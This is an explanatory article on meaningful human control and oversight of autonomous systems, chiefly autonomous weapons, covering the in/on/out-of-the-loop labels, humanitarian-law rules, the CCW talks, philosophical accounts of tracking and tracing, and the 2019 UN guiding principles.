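# Meaningful human control and oversight of autonomous systems

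## What human control of autonomous systems means

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, govern what an autonomous system does and answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have held at the United Nations since 2014. A related civilian idea is human oversight, the monitoring of a system by people with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. Both respond to much the same worry, that when a machine takes over a person's task, nobody may be able to direct the result or be fairly answerable if it goes wrong.

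An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of armed conflict, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons are spreading fast and that their users will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where. The user chooses a type of target and an area to search, rather than a particular person as a soldier with a rifle does, and the weapon's sensors and software determine the specific target and the time and place of the strike.

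### Autonomy by function and degree

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy in its simplest sense as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By this definition, anti-lock brakes have some autonomy. Writers have often tried to rank machines by "levels of autonomy", but their rankings rarely match, and an advisory board to the US Department of Defense gave up on levels in 2012. Scharre and Horowitz think the trouble is that "autonomy" covers several independent things: how much a person can intervene, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs.

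Whether a system is autonomous depends on the task. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, but the passenger still chooses the destination and perhaps the route, so the car is autonomous at driving but not at deciding where to go.

Pilots and machines divide the work in a similar way when an air-to-air missile is fired beyond visual range. A computer finds an aircraft by radar and reports it to the pilot, who cannot see it, even in an image. The pilot weighs its altitude, speed and identification signals, and decides whether to attack. Some missiles then fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker and home in on whatever matches their parameters, and the pilot cannot call them back. Nearly every step is automatic except the decision to attack that aircraft or group of aircraft. Whether the missile is autonomous can therefore be answered only for a specified task.

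A system's complexity is a poor guide to what is at stake. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster because both run on a simple mechanical switch and need no person once they are set. The question of human control also arises when a weapon is only partly autonomous. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark objects to defending a weapon on the ground that it is not "fully autonomous", since automating only some of its functions might already reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

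### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role with three labels. A person is *in the loop* when the system must wait for human approval before each action, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can approve its actions or stop them.

Scharre and Horowitz apply the labels to one function, the selection and engagement of specific targets. The missile pilot is in the loop because the pilot chose the target aircraft. Crews of air and missile defences such as the American Patriot are on the loop when the system fires automatically at incoming threats. In 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing such supervised defences, mostly because an incoming rocket leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. The operator of the Israeli Harpy is out of the loop.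 The Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one, and the operator who launched it does not know which radar it will hit.

Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in the sequence of events, but give very little information about what that person knows or could change. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, use an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person is in the loop because no shot happens without them, yet they have no idea what they are shooting at or why. A fighter pilot is also in the loop and acts on what a machine reports, but can weigh the report against other knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and can decide not to fire.

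"On the loop" has a similar weakness. A supervisor may have a working off switch but too little time to use it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew of a fast defensive system may be unable to prevent a mistaken engagement, although they can prevent the next one. People also tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Someone who launches a Harpy after careful study of the area has arguably decided more about the attack than the person with the light bulb, yet has less control according to the labels. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls the loop itself an "unhelpful conceptual construct". That seems too strong, since the loop is still useful as a rough description of a machine, but it does fail as a standard of control.

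### The rules for attacks, and whom they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs attacks with autonomous weapons, as it does attacks with any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the first group. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the civilian bus behind it.

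*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander may not bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof.

The rule of *precautions in attack* requires the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians. If a depot stands beside a factory that empties at night, and waiting has no disadvantage, the attacker should wait until night.

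These rules are not written like a software specification. Proportionality in particular sets no formula for how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify, so the person who plans the attack has to judge it in the circumstances. In a statement to the treaty parties, the ICRC (2019) concluded that combatants must retain the ability to make such context-specific judgements when they carry out attacks.

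These duties fall on people and on states. Machines are not moral agents, as Horowitz and Scharre put it, and a person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is responsible for the crime. The chair of the UN expert talks made the same point in a summary of the 2020 discussions, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The summary lists, among the points that might command consensus, that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". A weapon therefore cannot itself break the law. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon fails and hits something that nobody chose. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots. Many people helped build and deploy the system, and quite possibly none of them is fairly to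 blame for the particular target. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. A short framework convention contains the general provisions, and five separate protocols deal with particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose a further protocol, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The parties have used this process once to ban a weapon before anyone had used it, in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That precedent made the CCW an obvious forum for discussing autonomous weapons.

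The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UN disarmament officials, define in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of a formal objection from any state. This is less than unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text through. But it also means that a single state can block everything, even by objecting only to procedure. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, so the whole meeting had to run informally.

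The argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, including those that see no need for new law. Ebo and Prizeman accept this but also describe the drawback. When the CCW stalled on anti-personnel mines and later on cluster munitions, groups of like-minded states wrote their own treaties outside it. On autonomous weapons, the parties have so far stayed within the CCW. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years but no mandate to negotiate binding rules, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The rule also affects the language of UN texts on this subject, since a phrase that no government blocks is often one that different governments can interpret differently.

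### How the demand arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" started in an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less categorical. It described the move from an aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors as only a small technical step. It added that this would be "entirely legal" if the system could be shown to assess the principles of international humanitarian law appropriately.

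In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a small British NGO that works on weapons law, set the two statements side by side. It replied to the doctrine note that the rules on attacks depend on people making moral judgements and choosing to comply when they could do otherwise, and are not problems for a machine to solve. Other groups had already called for human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and specified that the control should be over "individual attacks".

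A House of Commons debate that June showed why the word "meaningful" mattered. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a minister's assurance that a person always sets the parameters of defensive systems in automatic mode. Article 36 had anticipated this answer in April. Nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without some parameters set by a person, so the assurance rules out almost nothing. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must at minimum be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

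The CCW parties took up the subject the same year and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. The group first met in 2017, and the parties adopted its eleven guiding principles in 2019.

The phrase "meaningful human control" was already in wide use by the first informal meeting. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined why in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) and credited the phrase with several advantages. Diplomats with no technical training could use it, nobody had to predict how robotics would develop, and it left room for ethical objections that purely legal or technical debates tend to neglect. UNIDIR was not very concerned that the phrase lacked a definition, since the law of war also leaves terms such as "unnecessary suffering"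 undefined. Horowitz and Scharre were more worried, and warned of a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that would appear to settle the matter while only shifting the dispute to what "meaningful" means.

Supporters of meaningful human control want two different things from it. Some see it as a principle of design and use that helps armies obey the existing rules. Others see it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon without such control would be unlawful even if it complied with distinction, proportionality and every other existing rule. A state can accept the first view and regard the second as an indirect way of imposing a new treaty obligation. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find that international agreement extends only to the statement that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. Even those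 who want to require meaningful control have not settled what makes it meaningful.

A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR regards "judgment" as a more passive term than "control", and the difference is probably substantive. A commander can exercise judgment once, in deciding to send a well-tested weapon into a particular area, and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. "Control" suggests continuing influence over events after that decision. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary with the weapon and the mission. A state that wants to keep the option of autonomous weapons has good reason to prefer the American wording. The GGE chair's draft text of November 2024 used "judgment" and "control" together.

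### Control over a system and control over its effects

Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity about what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR found that some speakers meant the weapon system, others its critical functions, and others each attack, often without saying which.

Control over a system is the ability to steer it, override it or switch it off. Control over effects is the ability to determine, within limits, what happens as a result of using it. An operator can have much of one and little of the other. The pilot whose missile locks on after launch cannot control the missile once it is fired, but keeps a good deal of control over what it hits by firing it so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. Horowitz and Scharre point out that this is normal in warfare, since a stone cannot be recalled after it leaves the sling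 either. The Patriot crew is in nearly the opposite position, because they can shut the system down at any moment but may do so too late to save an aircraft.

UNIDIR observes that a machine can behave exactly as its designers predicted and still produce a surprising result, because the result also depends on the surroundings. A weapon that responds reliably to the heat of an engine will also respond to an ambulance's engine. More thorough testing does not remove this problem. Someone has to know what else is in the area and how long that will remain true. Article 36 noted that the usual defence of existing automatic weapons depends on an operator who both understands the sensor and limits where or how long it runs.

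Effects matter most under the law of war, since distinction and proportionality concern who gets hurt. Control over the system is valuable mainly as a way to control those effects, and sometimes there are better ways. The same is true outside war. A passenger with an emergency stop button has some control over a self-driving car, but an operator who keeps the car off roads it handles badly may do more to protect pedestrians.

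Two questions remain unsettled: what control requires of the people who are supposed to have it, and how much of that states have been willing to write into a UN text. Civilian law raises a third question, which is whether the people it appoints to oversee a machine can do so, particularly when the machine keeps changing after they have approved it.

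## The conditions that make human control meaningful

The earliest accounts of what makes control meaningful were short lists written for diplomats. Philosophers then built a theory around the idea, and an engineering group tried to turn the theory into design requirements. All of these accounts require a person who understands the system and can be held accountable for its use. They differ on how much that person must know and whether one person must know all of it.

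### Lists for the weapons debate

Article 36 (2016), the NGO that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", started from the premise that most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. It also repeated its earlier point that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not enough. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to reach a threshold. Four elements contribute to that control.

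The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A reliable weapon should rarely fail, and when it does, it should not cause the outcomes its users want to avoid. Transparency means that users can understand how the weapon works.

The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A commander has to know the weapon's target profiles, which are the sensor patterns it treats as targets, and whether any of them also match things the commander does not want to hit. The commander also has to know about the warhead, because a heavy explosive with a wide blast endangers people whom a narrow charge would spare. Article 36 thinks predictability depends even more on how the machine interacts with its surroundings than on the machine itself. When the surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer period of operation leaves the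 user with less control.

Human judgement and action must be timely, since a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A weapon that runs for a long time may also need a way to stop it. The last element is accountability, which should extend beyond the commander to the organisations that build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. In its original 2013 version, Article 36 asked only for information, a positive action by the operator and accountability.

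Article 36 ties these conditions to individual attacks because the law of war requires human judgement about each attack. But one attack may include several strikes on several objects. If an army began to count a week of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start would satisfy the wording of the rule, even though the commander had judged almost nothing about the particular targets. Article 36 therefore wants control at the local, tactical level. It doubts that national weapon reviews could keep the concept of an attack from broadening in this way, because reviewers would be applying the same concept that the weapon was helping to broaden.

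This argument also answers an objection in the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, that a duty to gather information about an attack adds nothing to existing law. Commanders already have that duty, but it protects civilians less as the "attack" grows, and a requirement of meaningful control is meant to stop that growth.

Horowitz and Scharre worked in the other direction. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and air-defence crews use weapons now, and asked what the acceptable cases have in common. They found three components:

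- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon.

The third component addresses a danger that the other two miss. A weapon that is lawful when it works properly can still hit many wrong targets in a single malfunction.

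Horowitz and Scharre also argue that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they already use without controversy. On that ground they rejected a 2014 standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness at least since the catapult, and have been able to abort or redirect a projectile in flight only with modern, advanced weapons. This objection is fair for a simple projectile, which lands before the scene has changed much, but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours. The objection largely does not apply to Article 36's more modest version, in which a means of intervention may become necessary as the operating time grows.

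Most present practice will naturally meet a standard drawn from it, so meeting the standard does not show that the practice is good enough. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the components, told states that describing how people control weapons today did not settle whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary, or whether the CCW should adopt it.

### Tracking and tracing

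The lists give conditions for control but no general theory of why meeting them amounts to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for one in the philosophy of free will. They drew on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. On this view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action, so handing part of a task to a machine does not by itself cancel anyone's responsibility.

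They took their account of the right kind of process from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory of "guidance control" has two conditions. The process must be *reasons-responsive*, meaning that the person can recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs rescue, but cannot leave the house, recognises the reason but cannot act on it. The process must also be the agent's *own*, which rules out brainwashing and hidden manipulation. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose to decide that way.

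Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the process to include the machine. If a commander acts through an autonomous weapon, the weapon helps turn the commander's decision into action, and the two tests apply to the people and the machine together. Reasons-responsiveness becomes the condition they call tracking, and ownership becomes tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effects. To make this more exact, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a system that reports whether children are present at a target, two conditionals must hold:

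- if children were present, the system would report children;
- if no children were present, it would not report any.

A good track record is not enough to show that these conditions are met, because at least one of them always concerns a situation that did not occur. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but had actually learned to detect snow, which was behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

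Tracking requires a system both to detect the facts and to vary its behaviour with people's reasons. If civilians enter the area and the commander has reason to call off the attack, the system must change course. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree and contrasts it with classical control engineering, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and a machine. A vehicle that nobody is steering can therefore be under more control, in this sense, than one with a confused driver.

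*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is incapable at the moment of the crash but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

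For human control to be meaningful, the same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group understands both, which creates a responsibility gap.

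It is less clear how deep the technical understanding must go. *Human-controllable AI (2025)* calls for people to understand how a system makes its decisions, which is more than knowing its capabilities and likely effects. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says the framework deliberately leaves the required level of understanding open so designers can adapt it to different settings.

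A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. Suppose a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she understands what it does and that she must answer for it, so she has meaningful control and is therefore plainly guilty.

### An example: the delivery vehicle

Suppose a firm sends small automated delivery vehicles through a town. A supervisor with half a day of training watches a dozen of them on screens in an office and can stop any of them. The relevant reasons come from traffic law and from the people on the street, who above all do not want the vehicles to hit anyone.

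In the first case, the software ignores any object lower than forty centimetres so that litter does not hold up deliveries. A toddler sitting in the road may be below that height. The engineer who chose the threshold knows this, and knows she would have to answer for an accident. The tracing condition is met, but the tracking condition is not, because everyone involved wants the vehicle to stop for a child and it would drive on as if the child were a bag. More training would help only if the supervisor could spot the child on one of twelve screens and press stop in time. A better sensor would fix the fault. A change to the street would also work, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that separate lanes can keep automated vehicles away from people they cannot handle safely.

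In a second version of the case, the firm has fixed the sensor. The vehicle now stops for children, gives way to ambulances and obeys the traffic rules on every street and in all the weather the firm has used it in so far, so tracking holds. The supplier's engineers know that heavy snow blinds the sensors, but they think the firm should decide where and when to drive. The supervisor knows that her contract makes her responsible, but she believes the vehicle can drive in any conditions. The managers have never asked about its limits. No one both knows the vehicle's technical limits and feels responsible for its driving, so tracing fails, though months of faultless summer driving may hide this.

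Improving the fleet's summer driving further would not help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend new forms of training and licensing for such cases. Here, giving the supervisor a proper course on the sensors and the authority to ground the fleet would be enough. Alternatively, the firm could leave her training and authority unchanged and make one of the engineers answerable for the whole operation.

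That cheaper repair exposes a weakness in the tracing condition. One well-informed engineer satisfies it for the entire fleet, even if everyone blames a crash on the supervisor with half a day's training.

### Four properties for engineers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) found tracking and tracing too abstract for a design team to apply directly. A designer still has to work out, for instance, who the relevant person is and how to confirm that this person understands the system. The researchers propose four properties that a team can work on, using automated cars and hiring software as examples.

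*An explicit moral domain.* Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic conditions in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral domain, which covers what the system ought to do. The delivery vehicle may be able to cross a school playground at break time, but it should not. Designers can enforce physical boundaries with geofencing, software that keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot quantify them. The group accepts that moral boundaries will stay blurred and wants people to decide when a system may cross them.

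People and machines need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A car is in danger if its driver believes the automation has control while the automation assigns control to the driver. With software that scores video interviews, applicants, employers and the algorithm's designers may all understand words such as "creativity" differently.

*Ability and authority that match responsibility.* The rule, which the group takes from earlier work on human-machine systems, is an ordering:

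ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. The delivery supervisor has the responsibility and a stop button, but little ability to control what she supervises. A manager who signs off the hiring software's recommendations without assessing any candidates is in the same position. Under this rule, the firm must either train the supervisor or relieve her of the responsibility, even if it has appointed an engineer elsewhere.

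Meaningful control requires explicit links between people's decisions and the machine's actions. A forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant decision, such as choosing the forty-centimetre threshold, knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that investigators can readily find the decision and who made it after an accident, which requires good logs. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this condition may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but without such links an outsider could hardly check whether tracing holds.

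The group developed the four properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines. The properties are a sensible checklist, but the brainstorming did not test whether teams that follow the checklist build systems that people control better.

### The charge of vagueness

Several states told the 2015 UN expert meeting that "meaningful human control" was too vague and subjective to add much. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes three imaginary states that all endorse the concept. One thinks it requires a person to approve each action, another accepts a supervisor with a veto, and the third thinks that writing the program is enough. She expects that listing the elements of meaningful control would shift the dispute to words such as "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". The lists also leave open whether the control that counts belongs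 to the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders the attack or the soldier who carries it out.

Crootof nevertheless thinks the vagueness may be useful. Two older rules prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury. Both clearly exclude the extremes and leave room for honest disagreement in between. She expects states to work out what the new phrase means in the same way, by applying it when they review actual weapons. Article 36 adds that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as open to interpretation until states say what control they require. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the ambiguity constructive because it makes dialogue easier, but say the phrase is a placeholder that now needs precise content.

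The comparison with older rules offers only limited reassurance. One of Crootof's own examples is the anti-personnel mine, which campaigners considered already unlawful because it was inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The general rule did not settle the argument, and the states that wanted a ban had to write a separate treaty. "Meaningful human control" would probably have the same limitation. It rules out having a person fire whenever a light comes on, but without a more specific definition, it does little to settle which of the weapons armies want to buy are acceptable.

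Crootof also proposes that no interpretation of "meaningful human control" may weaken the rules of distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack. If every attack required full awareness and an abort switch, a commander might have to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition, at greater risk to the crew and to civilians. This is a strong argument against absolute rules, but it depends on the more automated weapon being more accurate. Where it is less accurate, existing law also favors more human control.

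### Control spread over many people

A different objection is that the picture of an operator facing a weapon is wrong. In the kind of planned air strike that Horowitz and Scharre describe, lawyers, staff officers and commanders authorise the target in advance. The pilot who releases the bomb may have had no part in selecting the target, and finds it with the help of sensors and computers. Asking only whether the pilot has meaningful control misses most of the decisions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis should start from the military targeting process, and she thinks participants in the debate know too little about it. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

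The philosophical account can accommodate much of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant people can be designers, programmers or even legislators, as well as operators. The essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law goes further and treats human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. On this view, a weapon that does not fit those structures is impermissible. The danger of so broad a definition is that an army with detailed enough written procedures could always claim to have control.

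Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, comes fairly close to that position. He concludes that in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and people make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures guarantee the understanding that tracing requires. A general would have to judge whether the weapon can comply with the law where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off at once and how well its operators have trained. The general may have an official duty to make these judgments but be unable to make them.

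Whether one person must have all the knowledge is still disputed. Horowitz and Scharre say that no operator needs all of it, as long as each person answers for their own part and does not trust the others blindly. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from many people, but insists that it be brought together where someone can make an informed judgement. The case of the programmers and the commanders supports the stricter view, because each group could sincerely say that it had relied on the other. This can happen more easily when more people are involved in a targeting process.

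### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that tracking also has a gap. They require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose, and they accept that choosing the relevant reasons means choosing between norms and values. They have a fairly good answer for road traffic, where society has set rules through a public authority, but other settings have no such ready authority. They argue that an automated car should follow the traffic rules, and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's private interpretation of them.

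Kozlovski examines three attempts at a more general answer. In one, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems track only normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting rather than whatever motivates someone. Kozlovski tests this proposal with a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. The moral domain of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues works better here, since designers can exclude a passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

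In the third attempt, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons from proximal ones, such as a driver's immediate wish, to distal ones, such as general safety. The car acts on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. It lets their imaginary driver, Lucy, steer when she wants to, but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

All three proposals assume that the relevant reasons, once found, will favour one action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not, and calls this *reasons underdetermination*. A career in law may be neither better nor worse than a career as a clarinettist, nor equal to it, because no common unit measures both. An officer who faces a mutiny over unpaid wages may have good reasons both to negotiate and to punish. Software that scored those reasons to calculate the best response would rely on a common measure that may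 not exist.

The problem also affects tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, a doctor cannot justify the choice just by citing A's age when other factors favour patient B. She would need to know which trade-offs the designers had built in.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but suggests some directions. Software could detect such cases and pass them to a person. But if they are as common as he believes, a system that made no recommendations in them might be of little use. Designers could instead adopt a more precise criterion in advance, or a theory of control could be centered on something other than reasons.

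For the delivery vehicle, a criterion set in advance would often be enough. When it has to block either the pavement or the cycle lane to unload, there may be no best choice, but the town council can make a rule about which to block. The vehicle would then be following a decision made by identifiable people who could be asked to defend it.

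## How the 2019 UN guiding principles were framed

The eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties adopted in November 2019 refer to human responsibility, human-machine interaction and a "responsible chain of human command and control", but they do not include the phrase "human control". This wording is much looser than Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks, and it leaves out most of the conditions that philosophers and engineers attach to meaningful control. Most of the wording dates from 2018. The states added one principle in 2019, after a dispute over whether it should mention control.

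### From the 2017 conclusions to ten principles

At its first meeting, in November 2017, the GGE agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons in armed conflict. It also agreed that its work should not hamper civilian research and that it should look further into how people and machines interact. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* summarises these conclusions. They reappear in the later principles, except that the principles refer to "human responsibility" where the 2017 conclusions made states responsible.

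In 2018 the group met for ten days, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. He organised the discussion around a slide of the "touch points" between people and a weapon, which run from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. He also listed the terms delegations used for the human role, and the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces the list. It combines a verb such as "maintaining" or "ensuring", a qualifier such as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "minimum level of", and a noun such as "control", "judgment" or "supervision". The list has four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which allow 192 combinations.

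Delegations also presented four real systems to the group. One was an anti-tank artillery shell that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The shell releases two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires at a target if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. People choose the target area, but nobody can control the munitions or call them back after their release. The presenter argued that the shell's precision means it endangers a smaller area than a conventional explosive warhead would. A principle that required a person to be able to intervene until the moment of impact would have ruled out this shell, which at least two governments considered lawful.

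The group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" at its August 2018 session. The drafting was quick. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a new draft of the conclusions on each of the session's last three days. Delegations called the principles an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", but the group recommended another year of talks.

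### The dispute over the eleventh principle

The 2019 group had only seven official meeting days, and its new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three informal ones. His draft for an informal meeting in May listed proposed conclusions as sub-points under the ten existing principles. In June he proposed discussing some of them as new principles instead, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further drafts dated 9, 19 and 21 August. The group eventually added only one principle, on human-machine interaction.

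Delegates argued over "human control" throughout the final week. The chair presented a draft on the evening of 19 August under which the group would have spent part of the next two years reaching common understandings of human control. The next day Russia, which had stayed away from the informal meetings, asked for a long list of changes. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, reports that Russia tried to remove every mention of human control, ethics and morality, and objected to any reference to international law other than IHL. Wareham (2019), in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, complained that delegates were gradually replacing "human control" with weaker terms such as "human element" and "human judgment".

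In a second report, *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) names the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the states that refused to include "human control" in the new principle. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, write that the phrase was dropped from the final report at American insistence, and that Brazil and Costa Rica were among those who objected. Acheson and Wareham both campaign for a ban, but the SIPRI chapter supports their account of the American role. Acheson also claims that the four governments objected to the phrase because they were already developing such weapons, which is plausible but much harder to check because it concerns their motives.

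Australia and the United States, which opposed the phrase, also argued that people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. Australia offered the idea of a "system of control", meaning all the procedures that keep its forces under human direction, from weapon design to training and use. The United States kept to "human judgment", the term in the Pentagon's directive, but said it was willing to discuss human control in future.

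The group recommended dropping the word "possible" and adopting all eleven principles, and the CCW parties did so at their meeting of 13–15 November 2019. The group put the new principle third, so every later one moved down a letter. The principle on the chain of command was (c) in the 2018 report and is now (d), with the same wording.

### The eleven principles by subject

| Subject | Letter in 2019 | Content | Letter in 2018 |
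|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (a) | Full application of IHL to all weapon systems | (a) |
| | (e) | A legal review of each new weapon | (d) |
| | (h) | Possible use of the technology to uphold compliance with IHL | (g) |
| People | (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems | (b) |
| | (c) | Human-machine interaction that ensures lawful use | none |
| | (d) | Accountability, including through a chain of human command and control | (c) |
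| Risk | (f) | Protection against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups | (e) |
| | (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation from design to deployment | (f) |
| Policy | (i) | No treatment of the technology as if it were human | (h) |
| | (j) | No hindrance to peaceful uses | (i) |
| | (k) | The CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue | (j) |

Some of the principles restate what states had already accepted. Principle (e) repeats Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons. The NGO Article 36 takes its name from that provision. In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes finds that (e) adds nothing of value. He says much the same of (a), because no government had argued that autonomous weapons were exempt from IHL.

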